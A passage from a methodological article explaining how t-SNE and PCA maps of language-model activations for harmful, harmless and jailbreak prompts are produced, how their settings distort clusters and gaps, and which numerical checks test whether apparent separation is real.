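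To reduce the cost, the program computes its gradient, the direction in which each dot's movement would raise the cost fastest, and moves the dot the opposite way. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, split the gradient into two sums. In the notation above, the push on dot i is

4 · Σ pᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yⱼ − yᵢ) + 4 · Σ qᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)

The first sum pulls dot i towards the dots of similar prompts. The second pushes it away from every other dot, however similar their prompts are. Attraction acts almost only between near neighbours, because p is close to zero for all other pairs. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) describes a common way to save time, which is to compute p only for each prompt's nearest neighbours, three times as many as the perplexity, and set it to zero for the rest. With a perplexity of 30, there is then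 attraction between each prompt and little more than its 90 nearest neighbours, and two groups only repel each other if no prompt in either group has one of these neighbours in the other.

In the first part of a run, programs multiply all the p's by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, and the later default is 12 for the first 250. The extra attraction pulls similar prompts into tight clusters with a lot of empty space between them, so the clusters can move past one another into a good overall arrangement. When the exaggeration ends, the clusters expand again.

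A run normally ends near a local minimum, an arrangement that no small movement of the dots would improve. There are many such minima, and which one a run reaches depends on where the dots started and how large the steps were. Some runs stop before getting near one. In the example in *Simple usage*, a guide to the Python library openTSNE, the run reached its limit of 500 steps while the KL divergence, the quantity t-SNE minimizes, was still falling slowly, from 2.509 to 2.495 over the last 50 steps.

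Van der Maaten and Hinton considered the local minima a major weakness but didn't reject the method, because the quality of the maps varied little from run to run. A lower loss also may not mean a better map. Li and Mossel proved that, when σ is fixed and a large number of points are spread at random over a high-dimensional sphere, the map with the lowest possible loss squeezes nearly all the points into one tiny spot. They suggest that some t-SNE maps may be useful because the algorithm stops at a good local minimum.

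### The crowding problem

The older method, SNE, used a Gaussian in the plane as well as in the original space. Points in its maps tended to bunch up in the middle, with no gaps between groups. Van der Maaten and Hinton traced this to a shortage of room in the plane.

Doubling a circle's radius multiplies its area by four, but doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If prompts are spread evenly through ten dimensions, then for every prompt within distance 1 of a given prompt, about 1,000 lie between distances 1 and 2. On a two-dimensional map where points are also spread evenly, there is room for only three. Ten dimensions also allow 11 points that are all equally far from one another, while a plane allows only three.

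A map that shows the smallest distances correctly must therefore put moderately distant prompts much too far away. SNE measures similarity on the map with a Gaussian, which falls off so fast that these misplaced dots come out less similar than their affinities require. Each one so exerts a slight pull, and the many small pulls together draw the dots towards the centre of the map.

The t-distribution falls off much more slowly. Compare how far apart two dots must be for their similarity to drop to a given fraction of its maximum:

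| Fraction of maximum similarity | Distance with a Gaussian | Distance with a t-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| 1/100 | 2.1 | 9.9 |

Near neighbours end up about as far apart as before, but moderately dissimilar prompts can sit almost five times as far apart without any force pulling them back together. The white space between a harmful and a harmless cloud therefore comes partly from the choice of curve, and its width can't be converted back into a distance between activations.

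### The settings and what they change

Zhou and colleagues list their t-SNE settings in an appendix, which many papers with t-SNE maps don't do. The table compares these settings with the choices in two methodological papers.

| Setting | Zhou and colleagues | van der Maaten and Hinton | Kobak and Berens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30 | 40 | 30, averaged with 1% of n in larger datasets |
| Learning rate | 500 | 100, then adjusted automatically | n/12, but at least 200 |
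| Steps | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Starting positions | not given | random | first two principal components |
| PCA beforehand | not given | to 30 dimensions | to 50 dimensions |
| Distance | not given | Euclidean | Euclidean |
| Seed | 42 | not given | 42 |

Perplexity has the most visible effect. Raising it makes points attract others from farther away, which pulls related groups together and blurs the detail inside them. Lowering it does the reverse and can break a cloud into small clumps. Van der Maaten and Hinton recommend values between 5 and 50 and call the method "fairly robust" to the choice. The company Two Six Technologies compared many combinations of settings and found that the best value for a dataset most likely lies between 2 and 16.

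The same perplexity is a larger share of a small sample than of a large one. A perplexity of 30 is about 0.1% of Kobak and Berens's 23,822 mouse cells, but 15% of a sample of 200 prompts. For n prompts, the maximum perplexity is n − 1, at which t-SNE weights all the other prompts equally for each prompt. Li and Mossel show that the best map at this maximum puts every dot in the same place, so a perplexity of 30 is meaningless for 31 prompts or fewer.

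Small groups have problems well before that. Suppose a plot contains 500 harmful, 500 harmless and 20 jailbreak prompts, with a perplexity of 30. Each jailbreak prompt has only 19 others of its kind, which is too few for that perplexity, so part of its affinity must go to harmful or harmless prompts even if they are very far away. Kobak and Berens saw the effect in a map of mouse retina cells made with a large perplexity, where a few rare and very distinct cell types ended up in the middle instead of on the edge. If the 20 jailbreak dots appear between the harmful and harmless clouds, this could be the reason.

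Starting positions mostly affect where groups lie in relation to one another. Kobak and Berens generated 15,500 artificial points in 15 groups, which belonged to three larger classes. With a random start, t-SNE showed all 15 groups but scattered each class's groups over the map, in places that depended mostly on the random numbers. Starting from a PCA plot shrunk to a tiny size preserved much more of the large-scale arrangement and kept near neighbours together just as well. Harmful prompts on two topics may therefore land on opposite sides of a randomly started map for reasons unrelated to the model. A PCA start avoids some of this, but if harmful and harmless prompts are already apart on the PCA plot, the t-SNE map inherits that arrangement and doesn't independently confirm it.

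The learning rate sets the size of each step. If it is too low for a large dataset, the run ends before the map has settled, and a single group may appear in several pieces. This is rarely a problem with a few hundred prompts. Kobak and Berens's rule sets the learning rate to n/12, where n is the number of points, so 500 would suit about 6,000 points. Learning rates aren't comparable across programs, because some leave out the factor of 4 in the gradient. A rate of n/12 in one of those programs is equivalent to n/48 in scikit-learn, a popular Python library.

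Many researchers apply PCA before t-SNE, usually keeping 10 to 100 dimensions (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*). This saves time and removes some noise. But if harmful and harmless prompts differ mainly in a direction with little variation, PCA may remove that difference. Kobak and Berens found that using PCA first had little influence on their maps of cells. A researcher with a few hundred prompts can easily run t-SNE on the full activations too and compare the two maps.

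The choice of distance can change which prompts are neighbours. For example, if three prompts have the activations (1, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1), the first is closer to the third (1.4) than to the second (2) by Euclidean distance. Cosine distance compares only directions, so the first is at distance 0 from the second and 1 from the third. *SemCSE-Multi* (2025) uses cosine distance for its t-SNE maps of scientific texts. A few large values can also dominate Euclidean distance. Kobak and Berens take logarithms of their gene counts to prevent a handful of very active genes from doing this, and a few unusually large numbers in an activation could cause the same problem.

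The seed fixes the random numbers so that another person can repeat the run, but it doesn't make the result more correct and may not even make the run repeatable. Zhou and colleagues used a t-SNE program from RAPIDS, a collection of software for graphics processors. According to an older version of the RAPIDS documentation, two runs with the same seed may still differ somewhat, while according to NVIDIA's newer documentation, the default method now gives identical results. Both versions describe an automatic mode, on by default, that adjusts the learning rate to the size of the dataset, and the older version lists perplexity among the settings this mode adjusts. Unless Zhou and colleagues turned it off, some of the numbers in their appendix may not be the ones that produced the maps.

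With so many settings, t-SNE can produce many different maps from the same activations. The t-viSNE program computes 500 maps of a dataset by varying perplexity, learning rate and number of steps, then shows the user 25 that differ as much as possible. Van der Maaten and Hinton saw little harm in running t-SNE several times and keeping the best map, since the purpose is to see structure in the data, not to make predictions. That is reasonable for exploring data, but much less so when the map is the evidence that two groups separate.

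### Positions without a formula

t-SNE produces only a list of positions, one for each prompt in the run, whereas PCA also produces weights. De Bodt and colleagues call methods like t-SNE non-parametric. Because t-SNE provides no formula for converting a 4,096-number activation into a position on the map, a prompt that wasn't in the run has no position.

This is also why separate maps have no axes in common. Zhou and colleagues show one panel for each layer of a model, 32 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and each panel comes from a separate run. If the harmful prompts are on the left in one panel and on the right in the next, that doesn't necessarily mean anything moved inside the model. Rotating or flipping a t-SNE map doesn't change the distances on it, so its horizontal and vertical directions have no meaning in themselves.

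Separate t-SNE maps can put the same clusters in different positions, even when the data are very similar. *Online t-SNE for single-cell RNA-seq* (2024) splits 1,000 artificial points from ten clusters into an old set of 700 and a new set of 300 and maps each set separately. The clusters' positions differ between the two maps, even with PCA initialization. So a researcher can't draw a line on a map of harmful and harmless prompts, run t-SNE again on some jailbreak prompts, and use that line to classify them.

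The usual solution is to put all three kinds of prompt into one run. They then share a map, but the jailbreak prompts help to determine where the original prompts go. Consider again the prompt with neighbours at squared distances 1, 4 and 9 and a perplexity of 1.7, and add a jailbreak prompt at squared distance 2. If σ stayed at 1, the perplexity would rise to 2.7, so the search narrows σ to about 0.59:

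| Neighbour | Affinity before | Affinity after |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Jailbreak prompt, squared distance 2 | – | 0.19 |
| Squared distance 4 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Squared distance 9 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The neighbour at squared distance 4 has lost nearly all its pull on the prompt, though neither activation has changed. The new dots also repel all the old ones. Adding hundreds of jailbreak prompts may make the harmful and harmless clouds change shape, move or split.

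Adding even one point can greatly change a t-SNE map. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) drew points from two high-dimensional Gaussians, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added a single point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared. In many dimensions, points scattered around a centre are usually closer to the centre than to one another, so the added point can become a near neighbour of almost every other point. They chose its position to disrupt the map, and ordinary jailbreak prompts are unlikely to have such a large effect. But maps made with and without the jailbreak prompts will probably still differ in ways unrelated to how the model represents the original prompts.

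Researchers who need comparable maps can align a new map with an earlier one. Kobak and Berens placed the cells of a new dataset on the map of an older one and used those positions as the starting point for a new run, which kept the two maps aligned. The same approach could work for successive layers if each layer's map started from the finished map of the layer before. *Index t-SNE* (2021) adds a term to the function t-SNE minimizes, which attracts new items towards similar items on an earlier map. Its stated aim is to let a classifier trained on one map work on the next, which would also be necessary for reusing a drawn boundary. Each step takes about twice the computation and memory of ordinary t-SNE, but the method needs fewer steps.

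### Placing new prompts on a finished map

Another approach is to run t-SNE on the harmful and harmless prompts, freeze their positions, and then place each jailbreak prompt on that map. *Visualizing and Exploring Dynamic High-Dimensional Datasets with LION-tSNE* (2017) notes that there is "no straightforward formula" for this, but several approximations exist.

To add a new point to a finished t-SNE map, Kobak and Berens find its ten nearest neighbours in the original high-dimensional data and put it at the median of their positions on the map. They tested this by repeatedly removing a cell from a finished map and placing it again. Over 100 trials, most cells landed in the cluster they had come from.

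A more elaborate version also applies the t-SNE cost to the new point. *SemCSE-Multi* computes the affinities between the new item and all the old ones, starts its dot at the mean position of its five nearest neighbours, and moves it until the cost stops falling, keeping every other dot fixed. In Kobak and Berens's experience, this extra step usually makes little difference. The openTSNE library implements this procedure. It keeps the new points in a separate "partial embedding", and its *API Reference* advises against adding more points to that embedding.

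Biologists have used such placements to compare populations. In *Mapping the stereotyped behaviour of freely-moving fruit flies* (2013), researchers mapped the movements of male flies, then placed the movements of females on the same map. They placed each new point independently of the other new points, so the computation grew only in proportion to the number of new points. Placing jailbreak prompts on a map of harmful and harmless prompts follows the same design.

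The method depends on the new points resembling the old ones. Kobak and Berens warn that a cell with no good match in the original data can end up in a misleading position, and jailbreak prompts may well have no good match. In Shen and colleagues' joint maps, jailbreak prompts formed their own clusters in an early layer. They couldn't do that on a frozen map, where each new dot's position depends only on the old dots, so they would have to go in or between the two existing clouds.

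The median can also make small differences look large. Suppose the harmful cloud is centred at −20 on the horizontal axis and the harmless cloud at 20. A jailbreak prompt with six harmful and four harmless prompts among its ten nearest neighbours lands at about −20, well inside the harmful cloud. With five of each, it would land near 0, in the gap, and with four harmful and six harmless, at about 20. The researcher would learn more from the counts themselves, along with the distance to the nearest neighbour, which shows how close the match is.

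Parametric t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton announced as future work in their original paper, replaces the list of positions with a function. A neural network takes in an activation and outputs two coordinates, and training adjusts the network's weights, instead of the positions, to minimize the same t-SNE cost function. The trained network can place any number of new prompts without moving the old ones. Kobak and Berens point out that a network of limited size can't produce arbitrary layouts, so similar clusters are less likely to end up in very different parts of the map.

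For studies of the usual size, the main difficulty is the amount of data. A network that takes 4,096 numbers into a first layer of 100 units has more than 400,000 weights in that layer, and a few hundred prompts may not be enough to train it well. It could map the training prompts well and still place new ones badly. Testing it on held-out harmful and harmless prompts would reveal this problem, but not how well it places jailbreak prompts, because the network returns coordinates for any activation, even one very unlike those it was trained on.

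## Judging whether clusters and gaps on the map are real

When a t-SNE map shows harmful and harmless prompts as two clusters with white space between them, the activations may well form two groups too. But readers often take the width of the gap too literally. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that authors commonly misinterpret such plots, often by treating the distance between two clusters as a measure of how similar they are.

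### What t-SNE is guaranteed to show

t-SNE does reliably show groups that are compact and far enough apart. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved this for data that meet two main conditions:

- Inside a group, squared distances stay close to some value D. No pair is closer than D/(1 + γ), and each point has at least 51% of its group within D.
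- Between groups, every squared distance is at least (1 + γ log n) · D.

Here n is the number of points, and γ sets how much the distances inside a group may vary. If it is also true that no group is very small, t-SNE will very probably produce a map on which any two points in the same group are at most half as far apart as either is from any point outside the group.

For 200 prompts, log n is 5.3. With γ = 0.1, the distance between any harmful and any harmless prompt must be at least 1.24 times the typical distance within a group. This is a modest requirement, but one pair of similar prompts makes it much stricter. If two harmful prompts are only half the typical distance apart, their squared distance is D/4, so γ must be at least 3, and the groups must then be more than four times the typical distance apart. The theorem applies to large n, so these figures are only a rough guide to how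 strict the conditions are.

To separate groups shaped like Gaussian clouds, t-SNE needs only a small gap between their centres relative to their radius. If each of d coordinates has a standard deviation of 1, the points lie about √d from the centre of their cloud, but the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In 4,096 dimensions, those distances are 64 and 8. Arora and colleagues give an example of ten clouds with centres half a radius apart, which a t-SNE map shows separately but a PCA plot merges.

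Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, instead assumed that any two points in a group have at least a tenth of the affinity they would have if every point spread its affinity evenly over its own group. With suitable settings, the dots of such a group shrink into a ball during early exaggeration, and the ball is smaller if the group has little affinity with other groups. They didn't prove that two groups can't shrink onto the same spot, but they argued that this is extremely unlikely from a random start.

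Both results cover only the early part of a run. Li and Mossel note that later steps could undo the separation, and in their experiments the map changed a lot after early exaggeration ended. Both results also start from data known to have clusters, whereas someone looking at a map sees clusters and has to infer what the data are like.

In *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) checked the two sets of conditions on real datasets, and no dataset fully met either. In two standard image collections, 23% and 48% of the pairs within a group had too little affinity. Even the handwritten digits that Linderman and Steinerberger had used as an example failed. Prompts would probably fail too, because with a perplexity of 30 and the common shortcut of keeping only each prompt's 90 nearest neighbours, most pairs in a set of 500 harmful prompts have an affinity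 of exactly zero. But t-SNE separates handwritten digits well, so a dataset can fail these conditions and still produce a good map.

Yang and colleagues also found five datasets with clear groups that t-SNE didn't show. The maps looked like a single ball, a tangle or a diamond full of small fragments. For the three smallest datasets, they tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and two other ways of minimizing the loss. These runs often reached a lower loss, but the clusters still didn't appear. A different method showed the clusters clearly even though its maps had a higher t-SNE loss, so the problem seems to be the loss that t-SNE minimizes.

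The datasets had between 58,000 and 11 million points, and this kind of fragmentation is less likely with a few hundred prompts. Still, a map on which harmful and harmless dots mix is weak evidence that the model doesn't distinguish them. On David and Fomin's map of Gemma activations, for example, the two kinds interleaved even though a probe could rank them well.

### The same map from much weaker clusters

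Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE map can't show how strong the clusters in the data are. Their proof works because the affinities depend only on differences between squared distances.

Take two harmful and two harmless prompts, with a squared distance of 1 within each pair and 4 between any harmful and any harmless prompt. With σ = 1, a prompt gives its partner a share of

exp(−1/2) / (exp(−1/2) + 2 · exp(−4/2)) = 0.69

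and gives each of the other two 0.15. Now add 100 to every squared distance, so that 1 becomes 101 and 4 becomes 104. Since exp(−101/2) equals exp(−50) · exp(−1/2), and exp(−104/2) equals exp(−50) · exp(−4/2), every term in the fraction has gained the same factor, exp(−50). It cancels, and the shares are still 0.69 and 0.15. The perplexity depends only on the shares, so the search for σ also gives the same answer as before. The second stage of t-SNE uses nothing but the affinities, so from the same starting positions it produces the same map.

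The distances themselves have changed a lot. One way to measure this is the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be the average distance to the rest of its group and b the average distance to the nearest other group. The prompt's score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

and the score for the dataset is the average over all prompts. It is close to 1 for tight, distant groups and about 0 when the groups are no farther apart than their own members.

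| | Before | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances | 1 and 4 | 101 and 104 |
| Distances | 1 and 2 | 10.05 and 10.20 |
| Shares | 0.69 and 0.15 | 0.69 and 0.15 |
| Silhouette score | 0.50 | 0.015 |

Points with these new distances exist. We can construct them by giving each prompt its own extra coordinate, which is √50 for that prompt and zero for all the others. Any two prompts then differ by √50 in two of the new coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

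Multiplying all the distances by a constant doesn't change the map either, because σ grows or shrinks in proportion. Bergam and colleagues combined the two operations to show that every clustered dataset has "impostors", which are datasets with weaker clusters from which t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps at every perplexity. An impostor's silhouette score can be any fraction between 0 and 1 of the original's, so even a map with a perfect score of 1 could come from data with a score arbitrarily close to zero. Bergam and colleagues built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its map was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

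If a researcher runs PCA before t-SNE, adding a constant no longer leaves the map exactly the same. But in Bergam and colleagues' tests, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps.

An impostor dataset still has groups. Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change their order, so each prompt keeps the same nearest neighbour. In the example, every prompt is still closer to its partner than to the other two, though only by about 1.5%. The map correctly shows two groups and is misleading only about the size of the gap between them.

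### Why ignoring a constant can be useful

Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that this property may help t-SNE filter out noise, which could matter a lot for activations. Independent noise in thousands of coordinates adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, much like the extra coordinates above.

Suppose the noise in each of 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 1, and the centres of the harmful and harmless clouds are 32 apart, which is half the radius of a cloud, as in Arora and colleagues' illustration. The squared distance between two prompts from the same cloud is about 8,192, all of it noise. Between a harmful and a harmless prompt, it is about 8,192 + 32² = 9,216. The distances are therefore about 90.5 and 96, and the silhouette score is only 0.06. But t-SNE cancels the 8,192 that all pairs share and works with the difference of 1,024. The noise in the squared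 distance varies by only about 180 from pair to pair, so a prompt's nearest neighbours will almost always come from its own cloud.

Those two clouds are real. A flat boundary halfway between their centres would be 16 standard deviations from each and would almost never misclassify a prompt. A reader who saw only the silhouette score might conclude that the groups barely differ, so the t-SNE map would be the better guide. Bergam and colleagues show something similar in their figures. They drew points from two Gaussians in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, and as the dimension rose, the distances between points became more alike while the map hardly changed.

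Another point in t-SNE's favour is that it never uses the labels. Chance can produce clumps on a map, but it is very unlikely to put nearly all the harmful prompts in one clump and nearly all the harmless prompts in another. When a map shows this split, something in the activations must differ between the two sets, although the difference could be in sentence form or punctuation. This argument doesn't apply to clusters that someone notices first and explains afterwards, such as a clump that seems to contain the prompts about fraud.

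In Kobak and Berens's test on artificial data, t-SNE showed all 15 known groups even from a random start, which also supports using it to find groups. Researchers still disagree about how far to trust such maps. Bergam and colleagues call the subject contentious and cite de Bodt and colleagues' review as part of that debate.

### When all the points are about equally far apart

If the centres of the two clouds in the example coincided, t-SNE would build the map from only the random variation of about 180. Li and Mossel explain that this happens because, with the usual perplexity of 30 and points that are all about equally far apart, the search makes σ small, which exaggerates minor differences between distances.

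Bergam and colleagues started with a regular simplex, an arrangement of points that are all exactly the same distance apart. They proved that arbitrarily small changes to those distances, if suitably chosen, can make t-SNE produce any map it can produce from any dataset with the same number of points. In a demonstration with 200 points, they changed the squared distances by no more than 1% and obtained several very different maps.

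They chose those changes deliberately, so the result doesn't mean that random noise regularly produces two neat clouds. Real activations may also be far from equidistant. In Lin and colleagues' Llama 2 data, one PCA component accounted for 46% of the variance, which couldn't happen if the prompts were spread evenly in all directions. The danger is greater where the groups differ little, as in very early layers.

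t-SNE can also get the groups right and lose the detail inside them. Li and Mossel took 1,000 random points on a sphere in 20 dimensions, using only points whose first coordinate was above 0.74 or below −0.74. This left two caps on opposite sides of the sphere. t-SNE separated the caps cleanly, but within each cap it mixed up points that were originally far apart.

Part of this loss is unavoidable, because a plane has too little room. Li and Mossel proved that any method of drawing many random points from a high-dimensional sphere in two dimensions must place nearly every point close to one that is really far from it. So two clouds on a map of prompts may be real even if the closeness of a particular jailbreak dot to a particular harmful dot means little.

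### Prompts far from both clouds, and prompts in the middle

A jailbreak prompt may be far from both clouds in activation space, perhaps because it is much longer than the others or has an unusual format. But t-SNE won't place its dot far away on the map, because even an outlier keeps some attraction to other prompts.

Bergam and colleagues derived a limit on how far a t-SNE map can separate an outlier from the other points. They measured the widest empty strip between the outlier and the other points, then divided its width by the diameter of those other points. On a finished t-SNE map with many points, this ratio can't exceed about 3.27, even if the outlier is a million diameters away in the original data. In practice the ratio was rarely above 0.2, and some maps placed the outlier among the other points. In a sample of 5,050 users from a financial dataset, 50 of whom had committed fraud,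 a PCA plot kept most of the fraudulent users apart, but t-SNE mixed them with everyone else.

A jailbreak dot may therefore sit inside the harmful cloud because the prompt resembles harmful prompts, or because it resembles nothing on the map and t-SNE has to place every prompt somewhere. A researcher can check which by measuring the distance in activation space from the jailbreak prompt to its nearest harmful or harmless neighbour. If that distance is 90, while the original prompts are typically 25 from their nearest neighbours, the dot's position means very little.

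Points in the middle of the data cause the opposite problem, because they can disrupt the rest of the plot. In an experiment by Bergam and colleagues with 400 points in 2,000 dimensions, adding one point at the mean made two clusters disappear. Each point's squared distance to the mean was only about half its squared distance to another point. By a rough calculation with a perplexity of 30, about half of each point's affinity would go to the added point, and the rest would be spread thinly over the others. The effect persisted with 1,000 and 5,000 points, while PCA plots barely changed.

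Bergam and colleagues describe one dataset with no clusters and another with a silhouette score of 0.42. They prove that after one central point is added to each, t-SNE can't distinguish the two at a perplexity of 1, where only the nearest neighbour counts.

They ran a more realistic test on 2,225 BBC News articles about five topics. Each article was represented by 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa, so the data resembled activations. When they added 220 points, each the average of a cluster centre and ten randomly chosen articles, the silhouette score of the original articles on the map fell by half. Adding 1,100 distant outliers didn't damage the clusters.

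Few real texts would lie so exactly in the middle, but some jailbreak prompts could come close enough to matter, especially if their text is partly harmful and partly harmless. A researcher can easily check this by counting, for each jailbreak prompt, how many of the original prompts have it among their ten nearest neighbours. If the count for one jailbreak prompt is 150 out of 200, the researcher should make the map again without it.

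### Checks, in order

The quickest check is to rerun t-SNE with different seeds and perplexities. For 200 prompts, ten random starts at each of the perplexities 10, 30 and 50 give 30 maps. The starts should be random because a PCA start would give every run the same initial arrangement. If the harmful and harmless prompts separate on 29 of the maps, the result doesn't depend on a lucky setting. If they separate on only eight, showing one of those eight would be misleading.

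Rerunning t-SNE can't reveal that a gap is exaggerated, because an impostor dataset gives the same maps at every perplexity. Finding the same groups with spectral clustering, which groups points using a matrix of their similarities, adds little evidence that they are real. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that, with certain settings, t-SNE's early exaggeration phase behaves like spectral clustering, and they warn against using one method to verify the other.

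Computing the silhouette score in activation space requires only the labels and the distances between the original activations. If the score is 0.06 there and 0.8 on the map, the map greatly exaggerates the gap between the groups relative to the spread within each one.

Lin and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the silhouette score for real models. If the harmful and harmless groups are equally large and equally spread out, the score is about 0.39 for Llama 2, where the difference between the groups accounted for roughly 46% of the variance, and about 0.08 for Gemma-7b, where it accounted for 8%. t-SNE could show two clearly separated clusters in both cases.

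A low score doesn't rule out a real difference, as the example with noise shows. It means the prompts also vary in many other ways.

**Counting neighbours with the same label** tests whether the groups are distinct. For each prompt, a researcher finds the ten nearest neighbours in activation space and records the percentage that share its label. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the average would be about 50% if the labels had nothing to do with the activations. In the example with noise, it would be almost 100%, despite the silhouette score of 0.06. This measure uses only the order of the distances, so a dataset and its impostor get the same result. Reporting the silhouette score as well shows how large the gap is.

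Matched pairs can lower the agreement even if the model represents harm clearly. For example, the nearest neighbour of "How do I steal a bicycle?" may be "How do I repair a bicycle?", which counts as a disagreement. The researcher can avoid this by leaving each prompt's partner out of the count. Near-duplicates raise the agreement, so it is best to remove them first.

**Compare neighbours on the map with neighbours in activation space.** Two standard measures do this. Trustworthiness falls when the map shows false neighbours, and continuity falls when the map separates true ones. For neighbourhoods of k prompts, trustworthiness is

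T = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σ (r(i,j) − k)

The sum includes every pair in which j is among the k nearest neighbours of i on the map but not in activation space. The term r(i,j) is j's rank in activation space, so it is 60 if j is the 60th nearest neighbour of i there. Continuity uses the same formula with the map and activation space swapped, so it includes the true neighbours that are not among the k nearest on the map and uses their ranks on the map.

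A high T is weaker evidence of an accurate map than it seems. Suppose n is 200, k is 10, and each prompt has one false neighbour on the map, whose true rank is 60. Each prompt then adds 50 to the sum, for a total of 10,000, and T is 1 − 10,000/369,000 = 0.97, although one neighbour in ten is false. A map with the dots in random positions would score about 0.5, not 0.

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues mention both measures but caution that a single number can't show where a map is good or bad. Their program instead compares each point's two sets of neighbours and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either. If seven of ten neighbours are the same, the result is 7/13, or 0.54. On a map with jailbreak prompts, this score would be worth reporting separately for the jailbreak dots, since an average over all the prompts could hide that their neighbours are the least reliable.

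t-SNE can show clusters even in random data, a known pitfall that Chatzimparmpas and colleagues list but leave to future work to solve. A simple test is to shuffle each of the 4,096 coordinates separately across prompts, so that every prompt gets its first number from one random prompt, its second from another, and so on. This keeps each coordinate's values but removes whatever the prompts in a group had in common. If t-SNE with the same settings still produces clumps, similar clumps on the real map deserve little attention.

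The researcher also needs to shuffle the labels 1,000 times, leaving the activations unchanged, and recalculate the neighbour agreement each time. If the real labels give 93% agreement and no shuffle gives more than 58%, chance isn't a plausible explanation for the 93%.

Shuffling can't show whether the groups differ in harmfulness or in something else. Mapping two harmless datasets from different sources is a better test of that. If they are as far apart as the harmful and harmless prompts, with similar silhouette scores in activation space, the original gap may well come from differences between the datasets.

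### A restrained reading

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use t-SNE without reading too much into it. TERM is a defence against jailbreak prompts that adjusts a model's internal updates while the model writes an answer. Many earlier defences push activations in a fixed "safe" direction, and the researchers wanted to know whether different kinds of jailbreak prompts looked similar enough for a fixed direction to work.

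Four t-SNE maps for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each showed seven families of jailbreak prompts but a different set of harmless prompts. All four used the same t-SNE settings. Each prompt's position was computed from the change that the 12th layer made to the activation, averaged over up to eight steps of the model's answer and then scaled to length 1. Some families formed fairly distinct clusters, while others overlapped with one another or lay close to harmless prompts. The arrangement changed with the choice of harmless prompts, but no map had a single region that contained all the jailbreak prompts.

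Dang and colleagues call the maps "qualitative visualizations rather than quantitative evidence of separability in the original representation space", and they don't conclude from them that the model lacks a shared safety direction. They also say their PCA plots can't settle whether such a direction exists, and they use those plots only as a reason to try a method that doesn't need one.

The evidence for the method comes from the model's behaviour. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of jailbreak prompts the model resisted rose from 38% to 97%, and refusals of harmless prompts fell from 5.6% to 1.4%. These results don't rule out a shared direction either, since a defence can work without using that direction even if it exists.

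Dang and colleagues also measured separation numerically, based on how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. When the harmless prompts were mathematics problems, the AUROC was close to 1 in many layers. When they were harmless instructions instead, it was much lower in many layers and below 0.5 in some. Nikolenko and colleagues also found that the AUROC fell below 0.5 when they changed the harmless prompts.

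## Why a line on the map is not the boundary in activation space

A line drawn between two clouds on a t-SNE map corresponds to no particular surface in activation space, even when the clouds reflect two real groups of activations. Every straight line on a PCA plot does correspond to one particular hyperplane, though that hyperplane may not separate the groups well.

### What a line on a PCA plot stands for

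A PCA plot gives each prompt two coordinates, z₁ = u·x and z₂ = v·x, where x is the activation and u and v are the weights of the first two components. (PCA programs subtract the average activation first, but this changes only a constant.) A straight line on the plot has the equation

a z₁ + b z₂ + c = 0

and substituting the two formulas gives

(a u + b v)·x + c = 0.

This is a hyperplane w·x + c = 0, with w = a u + b v. A dot and its activation always get the same score, so the dot is on the same side of the line as the activation is of the hyperplane. If a line separates the harmful dots from the harmless ones, this hyperplane separates the same prompts in the full 4,096-dimensional space.

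Suppose a made-up model has only three numbers per activation, and the plot uses the directions u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v = (0, 0, 1). The line z₁ + 2z₂ − 3 = 0 becomes the plane with w = u + 2v = (0.6, 0.8, 2) and the constant −3. A prompt with the activation (2, 1, 1) has the plot coordinates 2 and 1, so its score on the plot is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Its score in activation space is 1.2 + 0.8 + 2 − 3, which is also 1. The activation (10, −5, 1) gives the same dot and the same score because it differs from (2, 1, 1) only in a direction that the plot leaves out.

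Since u and v are perpendicular and have length 1, each dot is also exactly as far from the line as its activation is from the hyperplane. If a new prompt is plotted on the same axes, its dot falls on the side of the line that matches its activation's side of the hyperplane.

But the hyperplane uses none of the 4,094 directions that the plot leaves out. A probe can use them, so it may find a hyperplane with fewer errors or a wider gap between harmful and harmless prompts. A closed curve on a PCA plot also leaves those directions out, so it corresponds to an endless tube in activation space, not to the closed region that Gao and colleagues picture around harmful prompts.

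Overlap between harmful and harmless prompts on a PCA plot does not prove that they overlap in activation space. If you hold one sheet of paper above another and look down, the sheets overlap, even though a flat board would fit between them.

*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) suggests that if a concept has an evident direction in activation space, the plot should show two distinct clusters. This is true only if the direction is among those along which the prompts vary most. The researchers checked their PCA plots, which compared positive and negative emotions, by training linear probes and testing them on emotions left out of training. That test would work even if the plot showed no clusters.

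### The lines in *HSF*

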